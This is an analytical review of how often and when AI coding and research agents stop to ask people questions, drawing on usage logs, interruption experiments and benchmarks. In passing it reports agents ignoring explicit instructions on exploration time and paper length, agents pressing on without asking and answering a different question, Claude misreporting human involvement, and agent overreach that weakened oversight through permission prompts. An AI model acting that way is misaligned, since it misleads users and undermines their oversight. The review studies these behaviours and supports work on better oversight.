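At most about half of these stops were clarifying questions. In a third, the agent needed something from outside, such as a password or a test result, and better instructions about the goal wouldn't have prevented all of those stops. Anthropic's count of Claude's stops therefore includes clarifying questions, approval requests and practical requests.

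The most common reason for people to interrupt, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because their requirements had changed. If 5–9% of turns end in an interruption, people break in with context or corrections in roughly two or three turns out of 100. An earlier question might have prevented these interruptions, though some, like the one about the README file, probably had nothing to do with missing information.

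Claude produced all these labels, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying sessions because of the company's privacy rules. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product asks when it should. Outsiders can check SWE-chat's sessions, so a public count of plain-text questions would be useful.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

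Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This fits the figures, but Anthropic points out that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

The experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so someone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Users who disliked working this way had probably stopped long before reaching that point.

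Turning off permission prompts is weak evidence of whether a developer wants clarifying questions. Auto-approval removes only the permission prompts, so a developer who is tired of approving every file edit may use it and still want the agent to ask which calendar the company uses.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This measure is broader than either kind of check-in, since it also counts step-by-step instructions from a person. The figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Agents could still be asking more questions on complex tasks despite the lower figure, because each question there may cover many more actions.

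### The moment before the code changes

Most of these figures show how often someone stopped the work but not how far it had got. SWE-chat does show that users often interrupt just as the agent is about to move from planning to building. ExitPlanMode, the action that marks this move, makes up only 0.1% of agent actions but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

By a rough estimate, users stopped one in three finished plans. This assumes that Claude Code accounts for 69% of the messages as well as 69% of the sessions, in which case users interrupted it about 7,100 times. About 1,000 of those interruptions would have followed a finished plan, and the agents finished 2,966 plans in total.

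Some of these users may have just declined the plan when the agent presented it, which is the purpose of the approval step. Either way, they objected before there was any new code to redo. This supports giving people something concrete to react to before the work begins, as plan mode does. The user can then spot a mistake in the plan even if the agent doesn't know what it is missing.

The plan has to mention the assumption, though. A user who has fiscal quarters in mind can object to "group the sales by calendar quarter", but "group the sales by quarter" will look fine to them. A plan also can't include a problem that the agent discovers only while adding up the refunds.

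The records contain much less evidence about runs that last for hours. The median turn took about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes in Anthropic's data and 55 minutes in SWE-chat. A 3% rate of questions therefore mostly describes short exchanges, in which the user is probably still at the keyboard and can quickly correct a wrong guess. An agent that works alone for hours may need to ask more often, but such runs are too rare to change these averages much.

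### One person, several agents

Short turns also become less typical of someone's day when they run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) recorded the highest number of agents that each user in its Codex data ran concurrently during a week in June 2026. It counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

Outside OpenAI, about 67% of users on business plans and 64% of those on personal plans never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools well, so Johnston and colleagues treat their usage as a sign of what heavy use may become, not as typical.

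On the day measured, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, or an average of three agents working around the clock. If every agent asked one question per hour of work, the median employee would get two or three questions a day and one at the 99th percentile would get about 71, so a rate that suits one person could overwhelm another.

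Johnston and colleagues measured running time, not questions. They exclude gaps of more than 30 minutes from the running time because these often mean that an agent is waiting for its user. Those gaps are the most relevant part of the record here, since their length would help show how long questions go unanswered. The models of shared attention require that information, which simulated users leave out.

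Wang and colleagues report that an internal Anthropic study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, describes employees who already handle competing requests from agents and build tools to sort them. Wang and colleagues also mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow rules for when to pass a case to a person. The company can adjust the thresholds when it is short of staff. How often these agents ask for help partly depends on how many people are available, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents needed little help.

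### What the developers recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice on when agents should stop and ask, but they emphasize different things. In its writing on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says an agent can act on what users really want only if it knows when to stop and ask. In the autonomy study, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to train their models to do the same.

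Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It prefers tools that let people see what an agent is doing and redirect it easily. Its usage data gives this view some support, since experienced users tend to turn approval prompts off, but the data doesn't show that their sessions were as safe without them.

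OpenAI, by contrast, mostly wants agents to state an assumption and carry on. Under that policy, Claude would probably skip many of the stops it makes to offer a choice between approaches. Whether this would be an improvement depends on the choice. Asking which of two ways to organise the same code may not be worth a user's time, but asking whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters is more useful because they produce different reports.

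We can't tell from the logs which guidance is better. Claude Code and Codex also differ in their models, default settings and users, so even a reliable comparison of how often each one asks wouldn't isolate the effect of the guidance.

### The questions nobody asked

Suppose the reporting agent builds its table on calendar quarters and the user replies, "No, fiscal quarters." The log records the correction, but not what would have happened if the agent had asked at action two. The user might have answered in three seconds and saved the agent 28 actions. Or she might have replied "the usual ones" and noticed the problem only when she saw the table.

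A wrong guess can also go unnoticed. If the user doesn't notice the calendar and commits the report, the session looks like a success. In the Morae field study, most participants who were asked about an ambiguous web task hadn't realised they had a choice, and coding agents may well hide choices in the same way. Counting corrections therefore misses some cases where a question would have been most useful.

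SWE-chat is also limited to sessions linked to committed code, so it may be missing sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything. Baumann and colleagues report an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, and estimate that it would fall to 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on a wider set of 20,574 sessions, which combines 5,785 from SWE-chat with exports from SpecStory, another logging tool. All of these sessions come from GitHub repositories, however, and company projects may look quite different.

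A low rate of questions also doesn't show that users want few. Some may have told their agent not to interrupt them, and others may not know to ask for more questions because they have never seen a good one. People who found the questions annoying may have switched to another product, which would make the remaining users look more tolerant than most. Logs also don't record what users had to put aside to answer a question.

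## What interruptions cost the people who answer

Experiments can measure some of the burden that session logs don't record. Researchers who study agents often cite two older experiments, in which people did office tasks while a computer or a "supervisor" interrupted them. In newer studies, participants have an agent working for them.

### Interrupting office work

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first showed 25 people videos of three computer tasks and asked them to divide each task into steps. The "best" moments for an interruption fell between steps that most people had identified, and the "worst" fell in the middle of a step that few people agreed on.

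Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised news clips and searched for publications online. Each student did every type of task four times, once without an interruption and once each with an interruption at a best, worst or random moment. The interruption was a news story that filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing.

Students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the program interrupted at the worst moments than when it interrupted at the best. They also rated it 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Random moments generally scored in between, but they differed significantly from the best moments only on time pressure. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took. In the news task, the worst interruption also covered the clip the students were trying to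 watch, which would be annoying in itself.

These best moments depend on the person's work, which an agent usually can't see. The best time for the agent to ask about fiscal quarters is before it groups any sales, but the user may be halfway through a sentence then. This conflict matters less if the agent can leave the question for her to answer when she finishes, without interrupting her. The pop-up in the experiment didn't allow that.

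Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human-resources manager with a full inbox. Each answered 12 emails without interruptions, 12 with interruptions about human resources, and 12 with interruptions about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. The interruptions were questions from a "supervisor" who phoned or messaged about every two minutes. Participants rated their stress and frustration on a 20-point scale.

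| Measure | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, people finished a set of emails about 10% faster when they were interrupted and made no more errors, but they reported about a third more stress. The times exclude the interruptions themselves, so the whole session wasn't necessarily shorter. The researchers suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption doesn't appear in their paper.

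Measuring only the time spent on the emails would have suggested that interruptions help. In Wang and colleagues' model, the penalties for notifying a person should therefore probably include stress as well as lost minutes. A question on the same topic as the person's work was also no less disruptive, so a question about the report may still burden someone working on the company's accounts.

Neither experiment closely matches supervising software. Answering a short email from a fact sheet requires little memory, whereas a programmer tracing a bug may have to rebuild a chain of reasoning after each question. The participants also had to respond immediately, but someone using a coding agent can usually put off answering for a while.

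### While the agent runs

People who supervise agents also interrupt themselves. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Nearly all of the employees used agents several times a day. The interviewees found it hard to predict whether a run would take seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent, though most couldn't follow its reasoning well. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

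The researchers then built SIDECAR, a side chat that reads the agent's work as it appears. It lists ideas to explore and decisions the agent has made that the user's prompt didn't specify. In one example, an agent building an app for shared dinners has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. The user can discuss the formula in the side chat and prepare an instruction for the agent's next turn. The agent keeps working throughout, so this is not a check-in. It is closer to OpenAI's advice to state assumptions, except that the user sees the assumptions before the work is finished.

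Sixteen employees tested SIDECAR by doing one task with it and one without, with about 15 minutes per task. Half made short videos and half built small web apps. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Without SIDECAR | With SIDECAR |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
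| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building in time to step in. Without SIDECAR, that participant understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. A list of decisions can therefore help even when the agent fails to identify when it should ask.

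The list also takes effort to read, and mental demand doubled. One participant, a designer who didn't code, was shown decisions about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent. Another felt caught in a loop because new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the last one. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The researchers measured attention and opinions, not whether the apps and videos were better.

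Keeping the user on the agent's tab is a sensible goal when the wait is just over a minute, but it would be a poor one for a three-hour run. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) design for people who are busy with their own work and look in for only a few seconds at a time. They want the task to continue when the user closes its window, and they want a returning user to see its state and any open question without rereading the conversation.

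Orvlet, a prototype by Jin and colleagues, shows a question at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and keeps it there until the user reads or dismisses it. This would let users choose their own breakpoints, which Adamczyk and Bailey's results support. But Orvlet's examples are small jobs such as playing music and running a countdown, and Jin and colleagues haven't tested it with users.

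### Checking partway or at the end

An agent can also stop to ask whether its work so far is correct. Unlike a clarifying question or an approval request, this kind of confirmation doesn't require the agent to know what it is missing. If the reporting agent shows its first totals at action 8, the user can see that they follow the calendar year.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began by watching eight people use three existing agents. When a result was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

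The researchers turned this routine into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time a person needs to confirm the work to the expected time for finding and redoing errors. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error comes at step m is

p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

In an eight-step shopping task where each step has an 87.5% chance of being done correctly, the first error comes in the first four steps in 41% of runs and in the last four in 24%, while 34% of runs have no error. Early errors also take longer to fix. If the user checks only at the end, an error at step 2 means redoing seven steps, compared with two for an error at step 7. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

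In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, and the agent made an error at the same point both times. With the checkpoints, the average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

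The benefit of checkpoints depended heavily on where the error was. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The 13.5% time saving probably overstates what users would get from this agent, because every run in the comparison contained an error. By the model's figures, about a third of runs would have none, and in those the extra checks only take time. The saving would shrink further with a more accurate agent. The experiment also counts the agent's working time, 78% of the total, as if the person had to wait for it. For someone who does other work meanwhile, redoing five steps may be less of a burden than two extra interruptions. On the other hand, the model includes only time, so it leaves out the benefit of catching an error before the agent emails the report to the board.

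### Approving without reading

The model assumes that people who check will notice what is wrong. In the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they had only five tasks to review. Attention can drop much further when requests are constant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at what they approve.

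Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. But about three quarters were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

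Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Tests that include actions people should refuse give better evidence of how carefully they review prompts.

In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should do. Participants who reviewed each action themselves approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. According to the website Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If accurate, this drop is the most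 direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. But the account is second-hand, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual review with an automatic check.

Poor prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with agents. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a file called `setup.py` looks routine, but the file can contain anything, so reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help much.

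These results may not carry over to clarifying questions. A user can't answer "calendar or fiscal quarters?" by pressing "approve", though a tired user might pick whichever option the agent lists first. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, roughly in line with the one in three estimated from SWE-chat. People seem to engage with a request when it is rare and contains a real choice. Agents therefore have a reason to make fewer approval requests and ask fewer clarifying questions, so that the important ones stand out.

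### How a ten-second answer can take hours

Benchmarks leave out the time an agent spends waiting for a person to return. Suppose the quarterly report takes the agent an hour of work, starting at 10:00. At 10:10 it needs to know which quarters to use, and after another 20 minutes of work, which currency. The user can answer each question in ten seconds, but she is in meetings until 12:00 and again from 12:10 to 14:00.

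If the agent stops at each question, it gets the first answer at 12:00. It asks the second question at 12:20, waits until 14:00 for the answer and finishes the report at 14:30. The two questions take 20 seconds to answer, but waiting for the answers makes an hour of work take four and a half hours.

The agent could instead spend five minutes checking the data for other gaps and send both questions at 10:15. Suppose also that 20 of the remaining 50 minutes of work don't depend on either answer.

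| What the agent does | Report ready |
|---|---|
| Stops at each question | 14:30 |
| Sends both questions together and waits | 12:50 |
| Sends both and does the independent work meanwhile | 12:30 |
| Does the same, then drafts the rest on a guess | 12:00 if the guesses are right, 12:30 if not |

Batching saves the most time here because it avoids a second wait. The user also has to recall the task only once. But as Jin and colleagues also mention, grouping requests can delay an urgent one. If the user's first meeting had started at 10:12, a question at 10:10 might have reached her, but the batch at 10:15 would have waited almost two hours.

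Drafting on a guess makes no extra work for the person answering if the agent would otherwise be idle and can cleanly replace the draft. Drafting still uses computing power, and agents sometimes revise badly.

Many products would let the run stall while waiting for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five scaffolds tested wait for approval without a time limit. It also reports that if the program restarts during the wait, it can cancel the open request, which the agent then takes as a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that frequent prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

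Developers can reduce the number of stops, but each method has a drawback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This method is only as safe as the sandbox's settings.

### Short sessions and borrowed tasks

Most of these experiments are weak evidence about people who supervise agents every day. The confirmation sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the SIDECAR sessions about an hour. Mark and colleagues say they can't tell whether people would get used to frequent interruptions or the stress would build up. Lab participants also worked on assigned tasks, so a bad result didn't affect their own projects. That may have made them less annoyed by interruptions and less careful about what they approved.

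Few participants in these studies were professional programmers. The eight people who built web apps in the SIDECAR study included four software engineers and two design engineers, but they worked on new prototypes rather than code they had maintained for years. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about their everyday work, but relied on self-reports.

The effort of recalling a task is probably the least understood of these burdens. The confirmation experiment suggests that checks take longer when people have more steps to review, but its tasks lasted about four minutes. A developer who returns after three hours to a question about a half-finished database change may need to reread the code before she can answer.

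## Where research agents needed people to step in

Research differs from most coding tasks because its aim can change as results come in. Suppose the user asks the reporting agent why third-quarter sales fell, and it finds that the whole drop comes from returned goods in one region. The agent now needs the user to decide whether it should investigate the returns or the region, a question nobody could have asked at the start. *InterDeepResearch* (2026), which describes a research system that users can redirect, similarly argues for involving them because early findings can reveal a more promising direction.

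There is much less evidence about research agents than about coding agents. It consists mainly of two case studies, one company's account of its own agents, and a few benchmarks. Only one of these benchmarks compares questions at different stages, and it covers 30 tasks and two models.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' original authors later graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for such a conference.

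One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector for when TabPFN, or a similar model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes much less accurate on new data.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for experiments, a virtual machine and web access. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, but Kirgis and colleagues describe no way for the agents to ask a person about the research.

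People stepped in three times during the runs:

- They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions.
- They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, after both agents had submitted papers that their own AI reviews rated "Weak Reject".
- They told the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were too hard to read.

None of this help came in response to a question from an agent. The extension came closest, because the agents' final reports had listed what they would do with more time. Nobody advised them on the research itself, and they did the rest of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, on their own.

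The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, criticised its hand-picked traits and small training sets. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which could make its control over the trait look stronger than it was.

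In the other paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent proposed a detector instead, which Nguyen thought largely copied earlier work.

### Whether a check-in could have saved the papers

Both agents settled on an approach far too early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods to test. After five hours and basic positive results from the first method, it ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, decided to write a paper about a negative result.

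That decision is the clearest point for a check-in. The agent had been asked for a working detector and was about to deliver an argument that nobody could build one of the kind requested. It could have asked whether that was acceptable, a question that arose only because its experiments had failed. Nguyen's review suggests he might have sent a short reply telling it to keep looking. He knew from his own work that these signals don't work, but he didn't accept that this ruled out all others.

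It's less clear that the agent would have found anything better. With the extra 24 hours, the personas agent tried one new method, which failed. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length, so they might have lost track of a person's answer too.

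The AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. An expert could have told the agents which problem would ruin the paper. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so the case studies identify a good moment to ask but can't show what an answer would have changed.

The personas agent had less reason to ask because its first results looked encouraging, so a fixed checkpoint might have suited it better. The scaffold already barred the agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper model started by the main agent, judged that they had explored enough. If a person had made that decision instead, the agent would have had to request approval at about the right point.

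Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same failures. This agent also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It began testing a candidate solution at a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. A check-in about the budget would have been useful, and ordinary code could have triggered it when half the money was spent.

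The evidence comes from five runs, including two pilots, on two questions, so it can't show how often research agents need help. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The case studies are useful mainly for their detailed timelines, which, unlike most benchmark scores, show what an agent knew when it made a bad decision.

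### What OpenAI counts as an intervention

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work in much less detail. It reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, so an agent may have finished much sooner. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

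OpenAI describes the interventions as "human steering" but doesn't separate help that agents asked for from help that people gave unasked. A researcher could have been answering a good question or stopping an agent that should have asked earlier. If OpenAI's researchers behave like the users in SWE-chat, they probably made most of their interventions without being asked, but the comparison may not hold because SWE-chat sessions mostly consisted of much shorter exchanges.

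The figure also doesn't show that the tasks would have failed without help. A researcher may interrupt to save ten minutes or because she has a better idea. And a substantial minority of the successful tasks involved no intervention.

These tasks probably left fewer big decisions to the agent than the two case studies did. OpenAI says its system can now do the work of a "research intern", meaning well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. The agents could still take up a lot of people's attention, because OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

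### Search agents that answer too soon

Benchmarks for research agents distinguish questions the agent asks from help it gets without asking, though most of their tasks are closer to looking things up than to running experiments. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 210 search questions that nobody could answer with confidence from the wording alone. Each describes something obscure using only features that it shares with a better-known alternative. The agent can search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knows the distinguishing details.

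GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly, and 67.9% when it received the missing details at the start. In a separate test on 50 questions, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when Deng, Huang and colleagues made it ask at least eight questions before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly. They varied how many questions the models had to ask, but not when the models asked them. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may ask more readily.

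GPT-5 answered 25.2% of the questions correctly when it could only ask the user, but only 13.7% when it could also search. Searching probably turned up a plausible answer, and the model stopped there. In 70.5% of the GPT-5 failures that the researchers analysed, the model had answered after asking little or nothing. Exploring before asking is good advice for an agent only if it can tell when its search hasn't answered the question.

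Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what real users leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out cases where a user rephrased a request after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first requests, 45% lacked a limit on the scope, such as a time period; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

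An agent could have asked about the time period immediately. Asking that early might not have produced the technical terms, because a newcomer to a field may learn the right word only from the first answer. The logs can't show which details the users already knew, and three people are a very small sample.

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the questions in three existing benchmarks. The three agents they tested rarely noticed that something was missing, and often carried on without asking even when they did. Their answers met the original request less well, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. A user could therefore check the citations and not notice that the report answers a different question.

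### Asking at each stage of a research report

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared asking questions at different stages of a task in *IDRBench*. They took 100 detailed research requests, each paired with a finished report, and shortened the requests by 10% to 90%. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the paired report, but was told to give only general guidance. The agents could ask once while planning, three times while researching and once while writing, with one or two questions each time.

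Seven models tried every task with and without the chance to ask. The main score, out of 100, averages five measures of how closely the agent's report matches the paired report. Asking raised the score by 6.4 points on average. The score rose in 74.4% of cases and fell in 19.9%.

For the comparison of stages, the researchers had two models ask questions at set stages on 30 of the tasks.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
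|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| While researching | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| While writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for both models to ask questions, although it allowed only one round and research allowed three. Asking during planning gave Llama 4 Maverick about 90% of the gain from asking at every stage. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro less than half, so later questions added a good deal. Even questions during writing helped slightly, consistent with the coding experiments, where late answers kept some of their value. With only 30 tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

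*IDRBench* favours early questions because the paired report is fixed before the agent starts. The simulated user never changes her mind after seeing a surprising result, so the benchmark can't test the situation that sets research apart. Its score also measures how closely the agent's report resembles one acceptable report, not whether the findings are correct.

The simulated answers seem reasonably realistic. When two people answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks, the average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8. The average with the simulated user was 78.4.

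When the models could choose whether to ask, they usually did so during planning, averaging 0.72 to 1.00 question rounds out of a possible one. They differed much more during research, from 0.29 rounds out of a possible three for Grok 4.1 Fast to 2.84 for Llama 4 Maverick. Grok still gained 8.0 points with about one round per task in total. The scaffold prompted the models to consider asking at each stage, so these rates don't show when they would have asked unprompted.

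### One round of questions, then a pause button

Citing OpenAI's deep research, Deng, Huang and colleagues say that commercial research agents ask for clarification once, before the search begins, and don't interact with the user again. This is a second-hand description of products from 2025, which may since have changed. *IntentRL* (2026) also trains research agents to clarify what the user wants before they start. It reports better results than the clarification steps built into existing systems.

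Some prototypes let the user step in during a run. Deep Cognition, the system described in *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025), asks about the scope at the start, then shows its reasoning as it works and lets the user pause it. *InterDeepResearch* also lets people interrupt at any point to change the direction. These controls are useful when the aim changes with the results, since the user may recognise a promising finding that the agent would pass over. But the user has to be watching when the finding appears, which is unlikely during a six-day run.

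*SteerSearch* (2026) trains agents to handle such interruptions. During training, a program inserts a new goal from the user after one to five turns, chosen at random so that the agent can't learn to expect it at a fixed point. The agent learns to change course when told to, but the user still decides when to intervene.
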